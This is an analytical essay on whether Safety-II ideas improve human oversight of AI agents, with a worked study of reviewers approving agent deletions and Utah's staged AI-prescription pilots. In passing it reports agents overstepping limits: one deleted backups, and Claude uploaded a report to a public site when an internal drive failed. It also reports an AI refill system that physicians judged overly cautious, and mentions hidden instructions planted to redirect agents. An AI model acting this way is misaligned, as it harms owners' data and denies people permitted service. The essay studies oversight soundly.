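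The reply holds only if someone can tell a good adaptation from a bad one before an accident. Provan and colleagues accept that this is hard, because everyday work gives less definite information than an incident does. The engineer's habit of skimming commands that list files is probably worth supporting, but skimming deletions is not. Many habits fall between these two, and Provan and colleagues offer no test for sorting them.

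### Leveson's case for designing hazards out

In a later paper on healthcare, Leveson argues that Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, has never been the main approach in any industry. Hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak. Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, and try to prevent them before an accident happens.

They also rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. In hospitals, staff can connect a tube to the wrong device and deliver a drug or liquid food into the wrong part of the body. The best solution is to eliminate the hazard by making the connectors incompatible, though these cost more than universal ones. Rules and careful practice come second because they only make the mistake less common, and detecting a wrong connection in time to reverse it comes last. For PocketOS, the equivalent of incompatible connectors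 would have been to keep the backups where the agent couldn't reach them.

Leveson's objection to the phrase "things that go right" also applies to AI. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and poison a river on the same day. Similarly, an agent can finish its task early because it deleted something that was in the way. Whether the session "went right" depends on what the person judging it cares about, so a company that wants to study successful sessions has to say which harms it is looking for and then check that they didn't happen.

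Leveson also warns that past success can make people overconfident, as it did at NASA before the loss of Challenger. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, worked hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in its operator's behavior led to a massive overdose.

The complaint that Safety-I is a straw man is partly true, but it applies better to engineers than to safety staff. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country, most checked compliance, wrote procedures, investigated accidents and audited workplace behaviour. They also assessed risks, so they were not purely reactive. Provan and colleagues call this approach "centralised control", in which an organisation decides in advance what is safe and then tries to make the work conform. This description is fairer than "reactive", and it fits a company that requires engineers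 to read every command.

Leveson also sees no reason for accident investigators to study how things usually go right, because they already know. Drivers normally stop in time because they press the brake, and the question is why one of them didn't. But Leveson's best example suggests that investigators do need to study what usually goes right. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before an operation, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and those patients had been fine. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse, and the usual conversation between doctor and nurse didn't cover it.

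Leveson uses the case to show that the fault lay in the hospital's procedures, communication and records. It also illustrates Hollnagel's claim that things happen in the same way whatever the outcome, which is the claim of his that Leveson finds hardest to understand. The nurse did the same thing as before, but this time it was wrong. An investigator who didn't know what nurses usually did would have recorded a simple failure to give a drug.

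Rae and colleagues want researchers to study work instead of accidents, because accidents are rare and known mostly from reports that investigators have already interpreted. Researchers also can't tell what was unusual about an accident by studying it alone. Leveson accepts part of this, since safety engineers also monitor systems in use to check that the designers' assumptions still hold. This requires someone to look at ordinary work, although Leveson would have them look for hazards and Hollnagel for adaptations.

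They also agree that people must deal with events that nobody foresaw, but Leveson says the design has to make this possible. People need a sign that something is wrong, accurate information while there is still time to act, and a way to intervene. The operators of the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but they lost their instruments and the means to act when the tsunami flooded the electrical equipment in the basement. Leveson is right that praising resilience would not have helped them.

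### The defence of incident reports

Carson-Stevens and colleagues see no reason to give up on learning from failures, which has served other industries well. They cite PINCER, a scheme in which pharmacists used information technology to reduce medication errors. Its developers began with descriptive studies of these errors and went on to run a randomised trial, which showed that the scheme worked and was worth its cost. None of the tools in Birkeli's review has evidence that strong.

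Carson-Stevens and colleagues also think hospitals have barely tried to learn from incident reports. Many reports have never been properly analysed because organisations have not paid for enough skilled analysts. They consider this disrespectful to the patients who were harmed. Their team analysed more than 60,000 reports from general practice and similar services. An organisation in Wales then applied the team's methods to errors with blood-thinning drugs, and its improvement project led to fewer complications and fewer delays in sending patients home.

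*A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* gives a less hopeful account of the same situation. The national reporting system for England and Wales had collected over 4 million reports since 2003, while an American aviation system that began in 1976 had collected about 1.25 million. Yet long-term studies had not shown that care was getting safer. Staff said their reports disappeared into a black hole. When hospitals investigated, they tended to respond with more training, new protocols and reminders to follow the rules. The article acknowledges that Safety-II lacks rigorous evidence of its benefits.

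Both sides therefore agree that hospitals collect many reports and learn little from them. Carson-Stevens and colleagues also object that if hospitals can't cope with reports of failures, they will certainly not cope with the far larger number of cases that go well.

Sampling answers much of this objection. Each incident may reveal a danger that nobody has seen before, so skipping one could mean missing that danger. But ordinary cases resemble one another, and a few hundred are often enough. With a random sample of 300 approvals, a company could estimate to within about 6 percentage points what share its reviewers had skimmed, whether it had 10,000 approvals or 10 million. It would still need a way to recognise skimming, and a sample that small would contain few rare dangers.

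Researchers can also use Safety-II to learn more from failures. Birkeli and colleagues describe a study of hospital investigations into "never events", serious mistakes that should never happen. The researchers looked for mismatches between the demands on staff and the resources they had, such as a ward with too few nurses. They found 144 in the reports, and the investigators had proposed no action for nearly half of them. When staff had not followed a policy, few investigators had tried to find out why. Carson-Stevens and colleagues would probably welcome this kind of analysis, because they want hospitals to learn from unsafe, mediocre and excellent care together.

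### From describing work to changing it

Verhagen and colleagues are sympathetic to Safety-II but list several reasons why hospitals struggle to use it. One is that Safety-II gives little guidance on what to do after analysts have described the work. In his book on FRAM, Hollnagel advises analysts to "dampen" variation that is getting out of control, but he doesn't explain how this differs from the rules and barriers of Safety-I. In the invented invoice example, the map showed the colleague's second look but not what the company should do about it.

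They also suggest that the right approach depends on how predictable the work is. A specialised clinic that performs the same procedure many times a week does well with strict routines. Extra barriers can make things worse for patients with several illnesses, whose care involves many departments. An engineer does both kinds of work in an afternoon. A company can write a rule for commands that list files, but it will have trouble writing one for every directory that an agent might propose to delete.

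Verhagen and colleagues would keep the task manageable by building on existing investigations. A hospital that already knows it has a problem with medication before surgery can study how staff handle it on ordinary days. After an incident, investigators would ask what was ordinary about the case instead of what was extraordinary. This answers much of the objection about workload, because failures determine where to look.

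Measuring whether Safety-II works is a more awkward problem. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, the measure it criticises. They suggest assessing abilities such as learning and responding instead, perhaps with methods from education such as portfolios, in which students collect evidence of their skills.

But if Safety-II makes more outcomes acceptable, it should eventually reduce harm. If a hospital improved its portfolio while just as many patients came to harm, the improvement would mean little. Safety-II is easier to evaluate in AI oversight, because planted tests give a catch rate that sceptics can also accept. If a company changed its approval screen after studying how reviewers worked, and the catch rate stayed the same, that would be evidence against the change.

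### How AI oversight affects the argument

All of these arguments come from other fields. AI oversight differs from those fields in ways that help both sides.

An AI system can make the same mistake wherever people use it. Suppose an agent proposes the same harmful command once at each of 50 companies, and reviewers, working independently, each have a 90% chance of stopping it. On average, five companies still suffer the harm, and all 50 escape it only about once in 200 times. If the developer changes the agent so that it can't run the command, all 50 are protected. This favours Leveson, because a good design protects more people as the number of users grows, while reviewers have to stop the command separately at each company.

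The same repetition makes a single catch more valuable. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 14% chance of refusing the command, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The chance that at least one of the 50 refuses is still above 99.9%, and if that reviewer reports the problem, the developer can protect everyone else. Most of the other companies will also have a failure they could report, but a reviewer may catch the command before the first failure happens. Hollnagel's advice to study what people stop is therefore worth more here than in a hospital, where a nurse's good catch may depend on the particular patient and ward.

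AI systems also change quickly. A hospital ward stays much the same over 16 months, the length of the Norwegian study of excellence reports. But when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, people no longer had to approve each command in most new sessions, so earlier findings about how they did so became less relevant almost immediately. Leveson's warning about past success applies especially strongly here, because reviewers may still trust habits that suited the previous version. A barrier such as a protected backup keeps working whichever model the company installs.

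Written policies go out of date just as fast, though. For a while after each change, reviewers have to deal with behaviour that no policy covers, and they learn about it before the policy writers do. Provan and colleagues recommend that organisations "plan and revise" instead of planning and enforcing. A company can only revise its plan in time if somebody asks the reviewers what they have started doing differently.

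Another difference is that software may take over the reviewer's job. According to Leveson, engineers keep people in systems because people can handle situations where nobody can define the safe action in advance. That reason is weak when anyone could recognise a danger from the text of a command, and the automated check in Anthropic's experiment did far better than the testers. The case for a human reviewer therefore rests on information the software lacks.

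Some of that knowledge goes unnoticed until somebody looks for it. Verhagen and colleagues describe a hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood thinners before surgery and phoned the doctors whenever a treatment plan looked unusual. The secretary had no formal responsibility for doing this. If the hospital had automated the secretary's official duties, it would have lost a safety check it didn't know it had. A company that replaces its reviewers could lose safety checks in the same way.

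Agents adapt too. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, it tried a public site instead, working around the obstacle as a resourceful employee might. Hollnagel values people's adaptations partly because experienced staff usually know which shortcuts their organisation can tolerate. An agent may not know this, so Leveson's preference for firm limits is easier to defend for the agent than for the person supervising it.

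How these arguments balance out depends on the particular danger:

| Situation | Whose advice fits better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can delete backups, although its work never requires it | Leveson | The company can remove the access, and then it doesn't matter how tired the reviewer is |
| A change to the code will corrupt next month's invoices | Leveson | The reviewer sees no sign of the harm while there is time to stop it, so the company needs better tests |
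| A directory of "test data" holds a colleague's only copy of some records | Hollnagel | Nobody who designed the agent or wrote the policy could have known |
| Reviewers approve a third more commands an hour than they can read | Both | Hollnagel's methods reveal how reviewers choose what to skim, and Leveson's approach would reduce the number of requests |

The third case can become the first once the engineer explains the refusal and the company protects the directory. But people will keep saving files wherever it is convenient, and the next important directory will also look like leftover test data to everyone except the person who uses it.

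## How a lab or a deployer could study its own oversight

A company that wants to find such directories before an agent does has few examples to copy. In *The normal work of creating reliability*, an April 2026 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein could not name a reliability team at any technology company that studies what people do when nothing seems to be happening. Such teams may exist, but if they do, they don't write about this work. The closest common practice Hochstein could think of was letting new employees shadow a colleague. Even engineers who favour Safety-II mostly use it to improve their incident investigations.

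AI labs have studied parts of their own oversight. Anthropic has counted interruptions in ordinary sessions and tested how paid strangers respond to a dangerous command, and OpenAI has been tuning its monitor to interrupt harmless work less often. These projects rely on logs and experiments, which don't show what an overseer knew. A deployer can ask its overseers what they knew, because they are its own staff. Hochstein suspects interviews are the best source for software work, since people do most of it alone at a computer.

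### A three-month study of 40 reviewers

Suppose a firm has 40 engineers who supervise coding agents. Each decides on about 50 permission requests a day, so the firm handles about 10,000 a week, and about 1,000 of those ask to delete or overwrite something. The example is invented, but its arithmetic shows what a study of this size can and can't establish.

| Weeks | Step | Amount | Staff hours | Decision it informs |
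|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Choose a task, define success, agree on terms with the reviewers, build the tools | One task | 120 | What counts as a mistake |
| 3–6 | Read ordinary sessions and all incidents | 120 sessions, 4 incidents | 34 | Whether the habits seen in incidents are unusual |
| 3–6 | Interview reviewers | 12 people | 30 | What to change |
| 3–6 | Plant harmful requests | 160 requests | 25 | Whether reviewers miss too much |
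| 3–6 | Audit real decisions | 300 approvals, 120 refusals | 35 | Whether the planted requests are realistic |
| 7–12 | Change one thing for half the reviewers and measure again | 160 planted requests, 140 refusals | 97 | Whether to keep the change |
| 13 | Discuss the results with everyone | 40 people | 60 | What to study next |

The total is about 400 hours, or 2% of the reviewers' working time over the 13 weeks. The study takes roughly a quarter of one analyst's time, three or four weeks of a software engineer's, and a few days from the two senior engineers who do the audit.

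The firm studies only deletions, because they are common enough to sample, some are irreversible, and someone can establish afterwards what the agent deleted. It decides that a reviewer should refuse a deletion if somebody still needs the file and recreating it would take more than an hour, and approve it otherwise. The firm keeps a copy of every deleted file for a month so that auditors can see what the agent deleted when they judge past decisions. The copies also make every mistaken deletion reversible for that month, so the firm may well want to continue keeping them whatever the study finds.

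The analyst reads three randomly chosen sessions from each reviewer and all four incidents from the past six months. In all four incidents, the reviewer had approved the deletion within three seconds, so a manager proposes a mandatory ten-second delay. But in the random sessions, reviewers approved 80% of deletions that quickly. Even if speed made no difference, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four incidents followed quick approvals. The incidents are therefore poor evidence for the delay, though it might still be a good idea.

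The analyst then interviews 12 reviewers, chosen at random, for 45 minutes each, replaying a recent session and asking how they decided. Twelve people are too few to estimate percentages, but enough to find most of the useful habits. If eight of the 40 reviewers share a habit, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is among the 12. In this example, several say they used to open another window to see who had last used a directory. This check takes about a minute, and they stop doing it when requests pile up.

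Meanwhile, each reviewer gets one planted request a week, which the analyst adapts from the four incidents and from good catches that reviewers have reported. The planted requests make up nearly 4% of all the deletion requests that reviewers see, which is about the highest rate that airports use. None involves real files. Reviewers refuse 48 of the 160 planted requests, a catch rate of 30%, plus or minus seven percentage points.

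The two senior engineers audit 300 randomly chosen approvals and all 120 refusals from the same four weeks, asking the owner of the files when they aren't sure. They find three harmful approvals and 18 refusals that prevented harm. Three in 300 is 1%, so about 39 of the period's 3,880 approvals were probably harmful. Adding the 18 harmful deletions that reviewers refused gives a total of roughly 57, of which reviewers caught 32%.

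This result agrees well with the planted tests, but partly by luck. It rests on only three cases, so the true number of harmful approvals could be anywhere from about 8 to 112, which would put the catch rate between 14% and 69%. The planted tests are far more precise, and the audit is a rough check that they resemble real work. The audit also shows how incomplete the incident file was. The file had four cases from six months, while reviewers probably let through several times as many in four weeks.

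The interviews suggest what to change. The software engineer adds a line to the approval screen showing who last opened the directory and when. Twenty reviewers, chosen at random, get the new screen, and the other 20 keep the old one:

| Weeks 9–12 | New screen | Old screen |
|---|---|---|
| Planted requests caught | 44 of 80 (55%) | 26 of 80 (33%) |
| Real requests refused | 80 | 60 |
| Refusals that prevented harm | 16 | 9 |
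| Refusals of harmless requests | 64 | 51 |

The new screen raised the catch rate by about 22 points, although the true improvement could be from 8 to 37. That range should be somewhat wider, because each reviewer took four tests and results from the same reviewer aren't fully independent. Reviewers stopped seven more harmful deletions but also refused 13 more harmless ones, a tradeoff most firms would accept. If the screen had added only ten points, the study would probably have missed the improvement. A firm of this size should therefore test changes that might make a large difference, or run the tests for longer.

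Keeping half the reviewers on the old screen protects the firm from mistaking the effect of some other change for the effect of the new screen. The before-and-after studies in hospitals could not rule out this mistake. If the agent's developer releases a new version in week 10, both groups get it. Both groups also get used to planted tests at the same rate.

### What a lab can do that a deployer can't

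A lab sees many more sessions than any one customer. Suppose an agent misreads a certain kind of file path and proposes to delete the wrong directory once in every 100,000 deletion requests. The invented firm, with 4,000 such requests in four weeks, would see this mistake about once in two years. A lab with 1,000 customers of the same size would see about 40 cases in four weeks, enough to recognise a pattern.

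A lab can also measure smaller improvements. To reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 32%, a researcher needs about 8,400 planted tests in each group. The firm would have to give each of its reviewers 420 tests, while a lab could give one test to each of 17,000 users who had agreed to take part.

Most importantly, the lab can remove the cause of a recurring problem. Gaube and colleagues list retraining and redesign among the interventions available in systemic oversight, but a deployer usually can't retrain or redesign a model it rents. If reviewers at many companies keep refusing the same command, the lab can train the agent not to propose it, then replay the old sessions to see whether the new version behaves better.

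A lab can't tell from its logs whether a user's refusal saved a colleague's records or only expressed a preference. A simple remedy would be to add an optional box to the refusal screen where the user can briefly explain the decision, and to let the deployer decide whether the lab may see the explanation. Because labs use their own agents heavily, a lab could also run the whole three-month study on its own staff, including the interviews, and then check its customers' anonymised data for the same patterns.

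### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

Utah is testing a planned review of ordinary AI decisions in medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-issued acne prescriptions to adults in the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain rules for 12 months and states that Utah does not endorse the product. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

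Human review loosens in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. (ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.)

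What each stage could detect depends mostly on the number of cases. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in one prescription out of 200, physicians recognise every error they see, and the last stage produces 1,000 prescriptions a month:

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one such error | Upper limit on the error rate if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 39% | 3% |
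| Review of every case afterwards | 500 | 92% | 0.6% |
| Monthly 10% sample | 100 a month | 39% a month, 95% over six months | 3% a month, 0.5% over six months |

Only the first stage can stop an error before it reaches the patient, and it is too small to reveal uncommon errors. The middle stage will probably reveal them, but by then a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week. That delay seems tolerable for mild acne but would not be for a drug that can do lasting damage in a day. In the last stage, an uncommon error could continue for months before it appears in a sample. Side effects would reveal some errors sooner. But if the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne, the patient may just give up on the treatment, and only the random sample could reveal the mistake.

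To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A sample of 100 cases gives only a rough test of agreement. If physicians would agree with 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still pass about 6% of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but a system with a true rate of 96% would fail about one time in five.

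Agreement can also come from physicians who approve too readily. Adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the first stage, where a physician's approval is still required, would show how closely the physicians read the recommendations.

The state has already published results from an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can act alone, after which they sample about 10%. The separate counts keep hundreds of easy renewals of a common drug from counting toward the 250 required for a rarer and riskier one. A deployer could likewise count cases separately for each type of command.

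In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the cases passed to them overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals that physicians questioned and 87 requests that they thought the AI was too cautious to renew. Excess caution rarely causes a recorded incident, so the state could learn about those 87 only by reviewing ordinary cases. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more requests, but it would then have to check whether physicians question more of the renewals.

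Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that in 97% of the pilot's recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. This figure is more flattering because a second physician looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so the second opinions could only raise it. If second physicians had also reread the approved renewals and questioned 9% of those, both would have approved only about 83%. An audit that rechecks only the disagreements can only make the system look better, so the invented firm's auditors read both approvals and refusals.

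All the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The company also rated the medical risk in cases where physicians and the AI disagreed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that no rating was higher than "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are useful because an agreement rate gives a missing lab result the same weight as a dangerous combination of drugs.

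The staged approach has critics. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the renewal pilot, and Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. The health policy researcher Michelle Mello warned that a vendor may change its tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Her warning suggests returning to full review for the first hundred or so cases after each model change, because the earlier cases came from a system the deployer no longer uses.

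### What EU law requires providers to collect

Some AI providers will have to monitor their systems after release. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on them, and Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers monitoring of models with systemic risk. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies a method of analysis.

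Article 72 will have little practical effect until the EU's postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. The duties of providers of systemic-risk models already apply. Both sets of duties fall on providers, so they would not bind the invented firm, though its developer might ask it for data.

A provider could comply by collecting complaints and incident reports, but it would then face all the difficulties of incident databases. Venkatesan, Helak and Sousane note in *Application of Safety-II Principles* (2024) that many reporting requirements in healthcare also still focus on what goes wrong. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count, and over what period. For the invented firm, the question might be, "Among deletion requests that reviewers decide on, how many harmful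 ones do they approve per month?"

They then classify the trend. Suppose deletion requests triple from 4,000 to 12,000 a month, and harmful approvals rise from 39 to 60. The share of requests that lead to harmful approvals has fallen from about 1% to 0.5%, so the trend is "mitigating". This means that more people or systems are exposed, but each exposure does less harm. Mengesha and colleagues take this as a sign that safeguards are working and recommend continued monitoring.

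However, the reviewers might not be the safeguard that worked. If they refused 18 harmful deletions in the earlier month and only 6 in the later one, their catch rate fell from 32% to 9%. In that case, harm per request fell only because a smaller share of the agent's requests was harmful, about 0.6% (66 of 12,000) instead of 1.4% (57 of 4,000). A provider that analysed harm alone would not notice the reviewers' decline until the agent got worse again. Even a simple count of the harmful requests they stopped would show it.

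### Whether the study is worth its cost

The hypothetical study takes 400 hours, which the firm should weigh against the time it would save. If all 40 reviewers had the new screen, they would stop about 14 more harmful deletions every four weeks. Each deletion takes three hours to repair, so this would save 42 hours, or about 40 after subtracting the time spent on extra refusals of harmless requests. At that rate, the firm would recover the 400 hours in about nine months, or sooner if one of those deletions would have taken down a live database, though a new agent may have made the screen obsolete by then.

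The copies of deleted files, made only for the auditors, further weaken the case for the screen. If the firm keeps making them, it can restore most files in minutes, so the screen saves it little. This cheap backup might then be the study's most valuable result.

Venkatesan and colleagues describe "learning teams" at an American health system, where 15 to 20 people from different professions meet for three hours to examine a process. One meeting therefore takes 45 to 60 hours of staff time, compared with 30 for the 12 interviews, but participants can correct one another. A deployer with six reviewers could start much smaller, by auditing 60 approvals a month and asking at the weekly meeting which request was hardest to judge.

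Hochstein points out that attention is also scarce. When every indicator is green, managers feel free to think about something else. A study limited to one task and three months is easier to justify.

### Reviewers' privacy and the risk of blame

A study like this records how fast reviewers click, what they miss and what they say about their work, so they have good reason to worry about who will see the data. Before the study starts, the firm should tell them that planted requests will appear, though not when, and agree in writing that nobody will use the results to discipline or rank anyone. Airlines made similar promises before they put observers in cockpits.

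Managers lose very little by keeping this promise, because each reviewer takes only four tests in the first round. If all 40 reviewers had the same 30% catch rate, about ten would still catch none of their four test requests, and about three would catch three or more. A manager who saw the names would mistake these chance differences for carelessness in the ten and exceptional skill in the three.

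The analyst can keep the link between names and results until the study ends, then delete it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Nolla to remove patients' identities from individual records for outside auditors, and a firm could likewise remove the identities of its reviewers and customers. Session logs need extra care because an agent that works on customer records may copy parts of those records into the log.

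When the auditors find that a reviewer approved the deletion of files somebody needed, the firm has to restore them and tell the owner. It can do this without naming the reviewer, but in a small team the owner may guess who it was. If people expect to get into trouble, they will stop giving honest answers in interviews, and the firm will lose the information it needs to fix the screen.

### Measures that become targets

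Once a manager promises to raise the catch rate to 70%, reviewers can easily reach that target by refusing more requests. Reporting needless refusals beside the catch rate makes this visible. Reviewers can also learn what planted requests look like, so the analyst has to keep writing new ones. Using the catch rate to choose between two screens is safer than using it to judge the reviewers.

Utah's 95% agreement target carries a similar risk because the company must meet it to expand its service. Nolla's chief medical advisor is also on the physician team that oversees the pilot, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Even if the physicians are conscientious, their close decisions about whether to agree with the AI have commercial consequences. An outside physician could check their judgments by reviewing some of the same cases without seeing the AI's choice.

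### Disclosing weaknesses

A firm that publishes a 30% catch rate tells customers, competitors and possibly lawyers that its reviewers miss most harmful deletions. Publishing the rate could also help attackers who hide malicious instructions in documents, hoping that an agent will follow them, because they would learn which commands reviewers tend to approve.

The firm can fix the worst weakness first, send the details privately to the agent's developer, and publish only the method, the sample sizes and the effect of the change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did something similar with the renewal pilot. It disclosed that outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse and that, after its own review, it considered harm to typical users unlikely, but it did not describe the vulnerabilities.

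Keeping everything private also prevents other deployers from learning from it. Hochstein thinks Safety-II has not caught on in software partly because there are no good public examples to work from. A firm that published its interview questions and the two versions of its approval screen would give other deployers something to copy without helping an attacker much.
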